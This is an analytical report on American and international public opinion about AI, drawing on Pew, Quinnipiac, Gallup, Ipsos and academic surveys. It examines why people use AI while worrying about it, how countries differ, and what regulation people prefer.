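People who speak at AI conferences have chosen to work on the technology, often for good pay, and many of them presumably liked it before they became experts. Their enthusiasm therefore doesn't show that other people would like AI more if they understood it better. In Quinnipiac's March poll, adults who felt they knew more about AI were both more excited and more concerned about it. Of those who felt they knew a great deal, 44% were at least somewhat excited and 50% were *very concerned*, compared with 12% and 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything.

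### Pressure from work and school

Four explanations could explain why Americans use AI more while liking it less: they have to use it, they benefit personally from something they think harms the public, they learn its faults by using it, or they fear for entry-level jobs. Polls can only partly test these explanations because most report totals for the whole country or for large groups, which don't show who changed or whether people started using AI before they started worrying about it. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly and publish how each person's answers changed.

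Some people are under pressure to use AI at work. In Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, from September 2025, 73% of users liked using AI for personal tasks but only 53% liked using it at work. Some of those who don't like it at work may have little choice. People also encounter AI without looking for it. Search companies put AI summaries at the top of results, and 60% of adults read them.

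Compulsion doesn't explain most of the growth, however. In Quinnipiac's polls, the use of AI to satisfy curiosity, which is usually voluntary, rose by 14 points. Its use for school or work projects went from 24% to 27%, a change small enough to be chance.

It isn't clear how many young people use AI in their jobs. Quinnipiac found that 21% of employed Generation Z adults used AI to help with their work, a smaller share than among older workers. Four months earlier, NORC found that 58% of adults under 30 used it professionally "at least occasionally". Someone who asked a chatbot for help once last spring would count as a user in NORC's poll but might well answer "no" to Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac's figure also comes from a small part of a sample of 800 workers.

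The Pew and Quinnipiac questions don't distinguish required use from chosen use. A study could track workers' opinions of AI before and after their employers introduced it, and compare them with the opinions of workers whose employers hadn't. If opinions worsened faster in the first group, pressure to use AI at work would be a good explanation.

### Private benefit and public cost

Dana, the bookkeeper, saves time with a chatbot and thinks AI will eliminate trainees' jobs. Giving up her chatbot wouldn't save any of those jobs, so she has good reason to keep using it. Drivers who complain about traffic are in a similar position. On this account, using AI is consistent with disliking it, because each person gets the whole benefit of their own use and adds almost nothing to the harm.

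Several polls fit this account. In September, CBS News found that more workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. In Pew's survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots made *them* more productive, but 40 of those 61 points came from people who said chatbots helped "a little". In the October poll, only 20% of adults saw a "big chance" that AI would make people more productive, and 38% saw little or no chance. A small private gain is enough to keep someone using a free program, even if it doesn't convince them that the technology will make the country more productive.

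The account explains why people use AI while worrying about it better than it explains why worry has grown among the young. For worry to grow, people would have to think that AI's harm to society had increased, or that more of it would fall on them. Under-30s do seem to expect some of it to fall on them, since 37% thought AI would be negative for them personally over the next 20 years and only 20% thought it would be positive.

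The people who gain from chatbots and the people who expect society to lose from AI must overlap, but Pew's published tables don't show by how much. A survey of the same people over several years could show whether those who start to save time with AI become more hopeful about its effect on society, or keep that judgement separate from their own experience.

### Experience of the tools' faults

People may like AI less because they have seen it make mistakes. Ipsos found that trust fell slightly among younger Americans and suggested that heavier use might have shown them more of its flaws.

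Americans who use AI are less negative about it than those who don't, which suggests that using it isn't what makes people dislike it. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* in March, found that 47% of adults expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. The figure was 62% among people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. The Annenberg survey also found non-users more negative. Trust hasn't fallen as use has spread, either. In both of Quinnipiac's polls, about one adult in five trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time. In the March poll, Generation Z (26%) was slightly more trusting than the country as a whole (21%), the opposite of what Ipsos found.

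These comparisons don't fully rule out the possibility that using AI makes people like it less. People who dislike AI avoid it, so users would still like it more than non-users even if using it gradually lowered their opinion. Someone who tried a chatbot, found it unreliable and stopped would tell Pew that they don't use one, and Pew would count them as a non-user despite their bad experience with it. Only interviews with the same people before they start, while they are using AI and after they stop could separate the effect of use from the effect of who chooses to use it.

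Some of the worry may come from the tools getting better. Gallup found that the share of Americans who say AI does worse than people has fallen since 2023 for driving (by seven points), financial advice (six) and medical advice (five). A program that makes fewer mistakes is more useful, but it is also more threatening to people who hope to be paid for the same work.

Some young adults say chatbots hurt their creativity, a complaint that has little to do with accuracy. A quarter of under-30s said chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it, while older groups leaned more clearly towards "helped". A student who can't write an opening paragraph without a chatbot may dislike its effect on them even when the paragraph it writes is good.

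### Fear for first jobs

The fear that AI will close off entry-level work fits the timing better than the other three explanations. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% in Gallup's survey. In Pew's surveys, the share of the same age group who were concerned about AI rose by eight points over roughly the same period.

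Polls differ on whether young people are unusually pessimistic about jobs. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, the highest of any generation and 11 points above the national figure. In Gallup's survey, the figure for under-30s was 75%, four points below the national figure even after the rise. CBS News (2026) also found in May that younger people were relatively less likely to foresee job losses, and suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason. The safest reading is that young adults have become more pessimistic about jobs, but perhaps no more pessimistic than everyone else.

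About 26% of employed members of Generation Z told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, compared with 30% of all workers. Quinnipiac asked only employed people, and only about their current jobs, so these figures don't capture fears about jobs people hope to get. Someone who is waiting tables while applying for office work can reasonably say that AI won't replace waiters, yet worry that it will replace office workers.

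To test this explanation, researchers could follow students into the labour market. If concern rose first among those looking for work that AI does well, and rose more after failed applications, that would strongly support fear for first jobs as the cause. If it rose equally among trainee nurses and trainee programmers, the cause would probably be something else, perhaps the news or a general distrust of companies. That distrust has grown, with Gallup finding that the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

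### Whether use is a sign of optimism

Half of Americans use chatbots, but that doesn't show that they want to live in a country full of AI. Although economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a person who opens a free chatbot has decided only that it is worth a minute of their time for one task.

The results for different groups in Pew's February survey show how loosely use and outlook go together.

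| Group | Uses chatbots | Expects a positive / negative effect on themselves | Expects a positive / negative effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 23% / 31% | 16% / 40% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 20% / 37% | 14% / 48% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 17% / 28% | 15% / 35% |
| Men | 50% | 29% / 27% | 22% / 36% |
| Women | 47% | 17% / 33% | 11% / 43% |
| Lower income | 41% | 17% / 32% | 14% / 40% |
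| Upper income | 66% | 34% / 24% | 23% / 33% |

Adults under 30 and upper-income adults are equally likely to use chatbots, at 66%. Upper-income adults expect AI to be good for them rather than bad by a margin of ten points, while adults under 30 expect it to be bad for them by a margin of 17 points. The two groups may differ because upper-income adults feel more secure. Most of them already have careers and savings, and they could profit from AI even if it made other people's work scarcer.

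The table is consistent with some link between using AI and liking it. Higher-income adults use chatbots more than lower-income adults and are more hopeful about AI, and YouGov's results suggest that users in general are less gloomy than non-users. But use is only weak evidence that a person has a better opinion of AI, and their age, sex or income can easily outweigh it.

People who use chatbots don't necessarily enjoy them. Only 36% of users told Pew that they enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, while 25% said not too much or not at all.

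The most quotable evidence that people use AI despite disliking it is Ipsos' finding that two in three AI users don't trust the tools but use them anyway. This may overstate their distrust, because the survey statement seems to combine two claims, and a user with only mild doubts might agree with it because the second is plainly true. In a separate question, most people familiar with AI said they trusted it to be accurate, consistent and unbiased, with privacy the main exception. Together, the answers look more like partial trust, which is sensible for a program that is often right. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers can benefit from it without trusting it much, and only 29% of users said they trusted AI enough not to check.

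People also seem to accept AI more readily as a helper than as an authority. This is the theme of Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which reports an opt-in survey from July 2026. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% said they would want a human and an AI tool to read medical scans together even if the AI had proved more accurate than a human, while 3% would rely on the AI alone. In the same poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule.

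## How other countries compare

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in the first half of 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, as were 50% of Italians, 49% of Australians, 48% of Brazilians and 47% of Greeks. In the Ipsos AI Monitor of spring 2026, Canadians were about as nervous as Americans and less excited. Americans differ most from people in other worried countries in how concerned their young adults are.

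### Concern in 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) is based on Pew's survey of 28,333 adults outside the United States, conducted between January 8 and April 26, 2025. Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, including Canada, Japan and all ten European countries surveyed, and in person in ten others, including Brazil, India and Nigeria. Australians answered through a randomly recruited panel, mostly online. The American figures come from Pew's June 2025 survey.

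Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Each median is the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked, not a share of their combined population, so Greece counts as much as India. The table shows 12 of the countries, and its last column is 100% minus the sum of the rounded answers.

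| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 4% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
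| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |
| 25-country median | 34% | 42% | 16% | |

The US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece had the largest shares of people mainly concerned about AI, but the differences between them are too small to rank them reliably. Pew interviewed about 1,180 people per country outside the US, which gives a margin of error of roughly three points for each country before accounting for weighting. The top five were also the only countries where the mainly concerned group was clearly larger than the group equally concerned and excited. Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

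Most South Koreans have some concern about AI, but they are much less likely than Americans to be more concerned than excited (16% compared with 50%). Another 61% of South Koreans felt both equally, so 77% were at least as concerned as they were excited, compared with 88% of Americans.

India's figure is low for a different reason, at least in part: a quarter of Indians gave Pew no answer. Among those who answered, about 26% were more concerned than excited, 53% felt both equally and 22% were more excited than concerned. Many Indians probably had no opinion, since only 46% had heard or read even a little about AI, compared with 95% in the US.

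Some of the differences may come from how Pew conducted the interviews. Listeners tend to favour the last option they hear, so if interviewers abroad read out "equally" last, as in Pew's American surveys, more people would have chosen it. Australians mostly answered online, as Americans did, and their results are almost identical to the American ones, while 45% of Canadians, who were interviewed by telephone, chose "equally". But Italians were also interviewed by telephone, and their results match the American ones too. The interview method is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between the US and countries like Germany.

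### Young Americans and their contemporaries

Young adults are less worried about AI than older adults in most of the countries surveyed, usually by a wide margin. In Greece, 18% of adults under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 59% of those aged 50 and over. The gap was 28 percentage points in Brazil, 24 in Italy, and 15 in Australia, Canada and the UK, but only seven in the US.

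The American age gap is small because many young Americans are worried. Of Americans under 35, 47% were mainly concerned about AI, the highest share for that age group among the 19 countries where Pew found a significant age difference. Young Australians came next with 42%, then young Canadians with 36%. In the other six countries, no more than 32% of all adults were mainly concerned, so their young people are very unlikely to be as concerned as young Americans.

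Older Americans don't stand out in the same way. Of those aged 50 and over, 54% were mainly concerned, a smaller share than in Brazil (60%), Greece (59%), Italy (58%) or Australia (57%). In several of these countries, older people were less likely than younger people to answer, so the age gaps abroad are probably wider among people with an opinion than in Pew's figures.

Pew conducted these interviews before the latest rise in concern among young Americans, of about eight points between 2025 and 2026. Young Americans may be even more unusual now, unless young people elsewhere have also become more worried.

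Other differences within countries also appear in American polls. Women are more likely than men to be mainly concerned in many countries, including the UK (47% of women and 32% of men). In about half of the countries, people with less education are more likely to be mainly concerned. People who spend less time online are also more likely to be mainly concerned. In Greece, 20% of people who use the internet almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else.

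In many of the countries, excitement is more common among adults who have heard a lot about AI than among those who have heard less. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This doesn't show that learning about AI makes people like it, and neither does the enthusiasm of American AI experts. The pattern also doesn't hold between countries. Americans have heard much more about AI than South Koreans but are much more concerned about it.

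### Nervous and excited at once

Ipsos asks people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" and, separately, whether such products make them excited, so a person can agree with both statements or neither. For its 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults in 32 countries from March 20 to April 3.

| Country | Nervous | Excited | Excited minus nervous |
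|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 67% | 26% | −41 |
| United States | 64% | 33% | −31 |
| India | 63% | 79% | +16 |
| Great Britain | 62% | 29% | −33 |
| China | 40% | 83% | +43 |
| Japan | 31% | 47% | +16 |
| 32-country average | 50% | 51% | +1 |

Some countries are high or low on both nervousness and excitement about AI. Indians are well above average on both feelings, and Japanese people are below average on both. Canada, the US, Britain and China are each high on one and low on the other, with China high on excitement.

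Each country's two percentages also show the minimum share of people who gave the same answer to both statements. India's add up to 142%, so at least 42% of Indians were both nervous and excited. Japan's add up to 78%, so at least 22% of Japanese people didn't agree with either statement. The US percentages add up to 97%, so as few as 3% of Americans may have agreed with neither.

Part of the contrast between India and Japan could arise because both Ipsos questions measure agreement, and people in some countries agree with survey statements more readily than people in others. Subtracting one figure from the other removes most of that effect, and leaves India and Japan tied at +16. So the two countries may differ less in how they feel about AI than the first two columns suggest.

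Answering habits can't be the whole explanation, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes survey results in which nervousness about AI in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by two. If Indians had only become more willing to agree with survey statements, the two figures would have risen by similar amounts.

Americans were 14 points more nervous and 18 points less excited than the 32-country average. Ipsos interviewed an average of about 735 people per country. If these were random samples, a difference between two countries would have a margin of error of about five points. Americans, Canadians and Britons are therefore about equally nervous, although Canadians seem less excited than Americans. *The British reserve* (Ipsos, 2026) groups Britain with the US, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as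 the more anxious English-speaking countries.

Attitudes to AI differ widely between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. In the Ipsos survey, Chinese respondents were 50 percentage points more likely than Americans to be excited about AI and 24 points less likely to be nervous about it. Pew's 25-country survey didn't include China, so there are no Pew figures to compare with these.

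### Where Pew and Ipsos seem to disagree

Brazil is one of the most worried countries in Pew's survey, with 48% of Brazilians more concerned than excited and only 10% more excited than concerned. Ipsos, however, found more Brazilians excited than nervous, so relying on either survey alone could give a misleading picture of Brazil.

Ipsos asks about AI products and services, which may remind people of a translation app or a photo filter. Pew asks about "the increased use" of AI in daily life, which encourages people to think about where AI is heading. Someone can enjoy using an AI app and still dislike the prospect of AI becoming much more common.

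The Ipsos and Pew surveys also differ in how they treat mixed feelings. Dana, the bookkeeper who uses a chatbot and worries about trainees' jobs, would probably agree with both Ipsos statements and be counted under each. Pew would ask her which feeling was stronger, and she would say concern. If many Brazilians feel as she does, Ipsos would find plenty of excitement in Brazil and Pew very little.

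The people who answered may also have differed, since Pew interviewed Brazilians in person, while Ipsos relies mostly on people who take surveys online. The interviews were also about a year apart. Only a survey that asked the same Brazilians both sets of questions could show how much each difference matters.

India's results seem even more contradictory, with 19% mainly concerned in Pew's survey and 63% nervous in Ipsos', but mixed feelings explain much of the difference. At least 42% of Indians told Ipsos they were both nervous and excited, and such people would often choose "equally both" in Pew's survey, which was the most common answer in India.

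The share of people concerned about AI was 11 points lower in the UK than in the US in Pew's survey, but the share nervous about it was only two points lower in Ipsos's. Timing may explain some of the difference between the surveys. Pew interviewed people in the UK in early 2025, and the share of Britons who told Ipsos that AI products excited them fell by eight points over the following year, to 29%.

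Americans and Canadians were unusually worried and unenthusiastic about AI in both the Pew and Ipsos surveys. The agreement is persuasive because the two organisations asked different questions and found respondents in different ways.

### Change since 2022

Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022, when 39% of respondents on average said AI products made them nervous. According to Stanford HAI, this rose to 52% in 2023 and was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. In 2026 it was 50% again. Ipsos attributes the 2023 jump to the introduction of ChatGPT and says attitudes haven't moved much since.

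The timing is close to that of the 14-point rise in Pew's American figure between December 2022 and August 2023. Whatever alarmed Americans in that period probably alarmed people in many other countries too, which would be hard to explain by American politics or American companies alone.

Small changes in the Ipsos average are hard to interpret because the list of countries has changed over the years. For example, leaving China out of the 2026 average would lower the share of people who are excited from 51% to about 50%. Adding or dropping a country can move the average by one or two points even if nobody's opinion changes. Changes to the list could hardly have produced the 13-point jump in 2023.

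Excitement about AI has slipped from an average of 54% in 2023 to 53% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. In the latest year it fell in many countries. In Britain it fell by eight points, which is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size.

Between 2022 and 2025, the average share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 52% to 59%. Stanford HAI reports gains of 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and nine in China. Nervousness about AI rose by 13 points over the same period. Americans similarly became more convinced that AI was useful and more uneasy about it.

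In Britain, by contrast, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype there. Only 35% of Britons said it had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, compared with an average of 54% across the 32 countries. Disappointment could plausibly explain why Britons are less excited about AI, but it can't explain why they are nervous, since a technology that disappoints people is less likely to frighten them.

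### Use at work and at home

Americans don't seem to be unusually heavy users of AI. Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025 and found that, on average, 66% had used an AI tool in the previous 12 months. The share was above half in all but one country.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, and Stanford HAI's report includes the results. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. People in North America and Europe also tend to be more nervous and less excited about AI.

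Stanford HAI's data on whole populations show more AI use in richer countries. Online surveys find more use in poorer countries, but there they tend to reach better-educated city dwellers. The researchers say the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. Both results could be correct, since office workers in Lagos may use AI constantly while most Nigerians, who don't work in offices, seldom use it.

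### What people want done about safety

People in very different countries favour rules for AI, and most prefer rules that protect people over rules that promote the technology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides the best evidence. It surveyed 14,239 people from opt-in panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country.

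The study used a conjoint survey experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one proposal from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

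Because the features are combined at random, researchers can work out how much each one matters. If proposals aimed at safety win more often than those aimed at innovation, the aim must be the reason, since the other features are the same on average. This has an advantage over asking people whether they support safety, because nearly everyone would say yes to that question, while here choosing safety means giving up something else.

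People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as large.

Twelve points understates how often people sided with safety when they had to decide. In about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't influence the choice. A gap of 12 points means that people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time. If the aim made a difference only in the other 57% of pairs, the share choosing safety in those pairs was about

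0.50 + 0.06 / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

or six in ten. That is a clear majority, though it leaves four in ten choosing innovation.

Respondents probably did not feel strongly about many of these choices. They picked the proposal shown first 56% of the time, regardless of its content, and about four in ten failed an attention check. Neither problem creates a false preference for safety, because each aim appeared equally often in each position. Respondents who passed the check had, if anything, slightly stronger preferences.

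The seven countries differ more in who they want to write the rules than in whether they want them.

| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred author of the rules | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Weak, could be chance | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
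| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Moderate | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Moderate | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Weak | No clear preference | International |

American views are not unusual in this table. Americans agree that AI needs regulation about as much as Britons and Germans do, and they also prefer safety. The only difference from those two countries is that Americans have no clear preference for international rules. Germans prefer safety even though they are less worried about AI than Americans are, with only 29% telling Pew that they were mainly concerned about it.

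Within the whole sample, however, people who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity. Income and education mattered more than left-right ideology, which made little difference. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs leaned towards safety about 8.5 points less than people with none of these.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth driven by technology. The Indian estimate is also imprecise. Only 5% of the Indian respondents had little education, so the researchers had to count some of them as many as 17 times to make the sample resemble the country. With such uneven weights, the 2,060 interviews are about as precise as 300 evenly weighted ones. The Chinese weights were nearly even, so this kind of imprecision can't explain the weak result in China.

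The Google survey seems to show the opposite. Ipsos asked people to choose between advancing science through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through AI regulation, and 58% chose innovation while 41% chose regulation. Americans were more evenly split, at 53% to 44%, according to Stanford HAI.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey set innovation against people's safety, while Google's set scientific progress against the protection of industries. Someone could easily care about protecting people but not industries. The wording suits Google, but the answers still suggest that public support for regulation depends a good deal on whom the rules would protect.

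A country's ranking can change greatly with the wording of the question. Indians had one of the weakest preferences for safety in the conjoint experiment, but in the Google survey they were the most favourable to regulation of the 19 countries in Stanford HAI's chart, choosing it over innovation by 54% to 46%.

Support for requiring companies to disclose when a product or service uses AI is high almost everywhere. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, an average of 80% of people across 32 countries agreed with this rule, as did 85% of Britons. The question only measured agreement and didn't include any downsides, so it probably overstates how much people care about disclosure, but the wording is unlikely to account for all of the support.

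None of this shows whether people abroad share the American wish to slow AI down. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals didn't mention slower development, testing before release or the loss of human control over advanced systems. A respondent who chose "people's safety against AI harms" after reading about policing may have been thinking of surveillance. The interviews for both their study and the AI Monitor took place before the incidents of summer 2026, so they don't cover how people in other countries reacted to the news about OpenAI and Anthropic.

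In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, the least popular combination was rules that favor innovation, are written by technology firms, and apply to one country. They argue that this combination is the closest to current American policy. American respondents preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms, which counts against that policy. But they had no clear preference between national and international rules, and choosing between short descriptions on a screen is easier than supporting a particular law with known drawbacks.

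## Why countries differ

People in much of Asia were more positive about AI than Westerners even before ChatGPT's release. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed Pew interviews from 2019 and 2020 with 32,330 adults in 20 economies. Among those who gave a clear answer, 84.5% in India and 78% to 80% in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan called AI a good thing for society, compared with 56% in the US and 43% in France. infoDOCKET's *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (2020) summarises a University of Oxford study that also found Western populations generally more worried than Eastern ones.

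The US was near the middle then, ranking 12th of the 20 economies, slightly ahead of Germany, Poland and the Netherlands and well ahead of France. By 2025, 50% of people in the US were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 29% to 37% in those four countries. Pew asked different questions in the two surveys, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they make it harder to explain American worry by something long-standing, such as religion or national character.

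Pollsters and researchers usually attribute the differences to people's trust in regulators, their hopes for the national economy, or how much they have heard about AI. Some of the differences may also come from the surveys, which reach different kinds of people in different countries. Ipsos (2025) compared attitudes with each country's median age and rejected the simpler idea that countries with younger populations are more positive about AI.

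### Trust in regulators

A new technology looks less dangerous to people who expect the government to stop companies from selling harmful versions of it. Ipsos thinks low trust in government could explain some of the nervousness in the US, where only 31% of people in its 2025 AI Monitor trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), and far below the average of 54%. Trust was high in many of the countries where people were most excited about AI, including Indonesia at 76%.

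Pew asked a similar question in 2025 about people's own country, the European Union, the US and China. The table shows the share of people with "a lot" or "some" trust in each to regulate AI effectively, for 12 of the 25 countries surveyed by Poushter and colleagues.

| Country | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
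| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% | 19% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% | 32% |
| Israel | 72% | 54% | 70% | 22% | 21% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% | 29% |
| Australia | 65% | 59% | 30% | 15% | 49% |
| Canada | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% | 45% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 24% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% | 50% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% | 28% |
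| Italy | 37% | 42% | 32% | 33% | 50% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 47% |
| 25-country median | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% | 34% |

In Pew's data, Americans had low trust in their own country, with 44% trusting it and 47% not, but trust was lower in five other countries. Ipsos' figure of 31% is probably lower than Pew's because Ipsos asked about the government, while Pew asked about "the United States". An American who distrusts the people in office may still have some faith in the country.

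Countries whose people trust them more tend to be less worried about AI. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between trust in one's own country and being mainly concerned about AI is about −0.5, so trust would account for about a quarter of the variation between countries. India strongly influences this result because it has the most trust and almost the least concern. Without India, the correlation is about −0.4 and trust accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

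The link also appears among individuals. In 19 of the 24 countries outside the US, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the excited group had this trust, compared with 16% of the concerned group. Pew can't make the same comparison for Americans because it asked the two questions to different samples.

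Canada and Australia provide the strongest evidence against this explanation. About two-thirds of people in each country trust their country to regulate AI, yet both countries are among the most worried about it. Among Australians who are mainly concerned about AI, 55% trust their country to regulate it, compared with 51% of Greeks who are mainly excited. The Japanese trust their country slightly less than Americans do, but far fewer of them are mainly concerned.

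Trust in foreign regulators complicates the explanation further. In the 24 countries outside the US, concern is about as closely related to trust in the United States (a correlation of about −0.6) as to trust in people's own country (−0.5). This may be because American companies make many of the products people use, and only a third of Canadians trust the US to regulate them. But French and Swedish people trust the US even less than Canadians do and are less worried. People in some countries might also be more inclined to give favourable answers in general, which could explain both correlations. Nigerians, for example, have little concern about AI and a great deal of trust in the EU, the US and China, but not much in their own country.

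It's also unclear whether trust in regulation reduces worry about AI or worry reduces trust. Someone who likes AI may see less need for strict regulation and so rate the regulator more favorably. Political loyalty affects the answers too. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party have more trust than other people. In the US, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents trust the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Some people who say they have this trust are mainly expressing support for the government. Interviewing the same people before and after a change of government could show whether worry about AI falls among those whose trust rises.

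*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a Thai study in which trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government overall. This supports the explanation less than it may seem to, because the government runs the AI in the Thai case, so the two kinds of trust are almost certain to be related. Companies own most of the AI that Americans worry about.

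### Hopes for the national economy

People may welcome AI because they expect it to make their country richer. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that excitement about AI tends to be highest in countries where the most people think it will benefit the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. Ipsos' 2026 AI Monitor relates this to whether a country is protecting its position or trying to change it. A disruptive technology gives countries that are behind a chance to catch up, which puts the position of leading countries at risk.

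People who have more to lose from disruption may worry more about AI, which would explain why Americans are so worried even though the leading AI companies are American. Americans as a whole may gain from those companies, but an American accountant with a good salary has more to lose than a young Indonesian who hopes to get a first office job.

Expecting AI to help the economy is already a favourable opinion of AI, which weakens the evidence. People who like the technology will probably say both that it excites them and that it will create growth, so a country with many such people will score highly on both questions whatever its economic position. To avoid this problem, researchers would need a measure of economic prospects that doesn't depend on people's opinion of AI, such as recent wage growth. They could also run a survey experiment that gives randomly chosen respondents a forecast of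 large economic gains from AI, and see whether it makes them less worried.

Several countries also don't fit the idea that wanting to catch up makes people more positive about AI. Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were already rich in 2019 and 2020, but they ranked second to fifth in Rice and Wu's data. Malaysia, which had more reason to want to catch up, was less positive (54%) than the US. Brazil and Argentina are much poorer than the US, but Pew found far more concern than excitement in both. Older figures from Visual Capitalist, which publishes charts of data from other sources, fit even less well. The ratio of people who thought AI would mostly help to those who thought it would mostly harm was 0.4 in eastern Africa, 1.0 in North America and 4.4 in East Asia.

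Within countries, income seems to have the opposite effect. On average across 32 countries, 70% of higher-income workers told Ipsos that AI had saved them time at work in the past 12 months, compared with 54% of lower-income workers. Higher-income Americans are also more hopeful about AI than lower-income ones. If having something to lose made people worry, higher earners should be the most worried in their countries. The explanation can still hold, but only if it is about people's hopes for their country rather than their own prospects, because a rich person in a stagnant country might feel safe while people there generally feel threatened.

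### How much people have heard about AI

Within many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more excited about it, perhaps because people tend to be wary of what they don't know. But several of the countries where people have heard the most, including the US, are among the most worried. An invented example shows how both findings can be true.

| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
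| Have heard a lot about AI | 50% | 20% |
| Mainly excited, among those who have heard a lot | 20% | 40% |
| Mainly excited, among everyone else | 10% | 20% |
| Mainly excited, whole country | 15% | 24% |

In both countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are twice as likely as their compatriots to be mainly excited. The poorer country is still more excited overall, even though fewer of its people have heard a lot. The national figures follow from the rows above them:

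richer country: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15%

poorer country: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24%

If awareness in the richer country fell to 20%, excitement there would fall to 12%, so awareness raises excitement. Excitement is still lower there than in the poorer country because people are half as excited at every level of awareness, for some reason that awareness can't explain.

Across 25 countries, Pew found a correlation of 0.81 between GDP per person and the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI. Concern was slightly higher in countries where more adults had heard a lot about AI, but that correlation was only about 0.36 and could be due to chance. More than half of Japanese and German adults had heard a lot about AI, but fewer than three in ten were mainly concerned. In Brazil, only 22% had heard a lot, and 48% were mainly concerned.

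Even within countries, excitement about AI could lead people to read more about it, rather than the other way round. Rice and Wu found that people who came across science news more often were only very slightly more positive about AI. For someone with a 50% chance of calling AI good, moving up one step on the frequency scale (from "sometimes" to "often", say) was associated with a 52% chance. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* also mentions earlier research in which trust in AI fell as people became more AI literate. Hearing a lot about AI and understanding it could easily affect opinion in different ways.

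### Who answers the surveys

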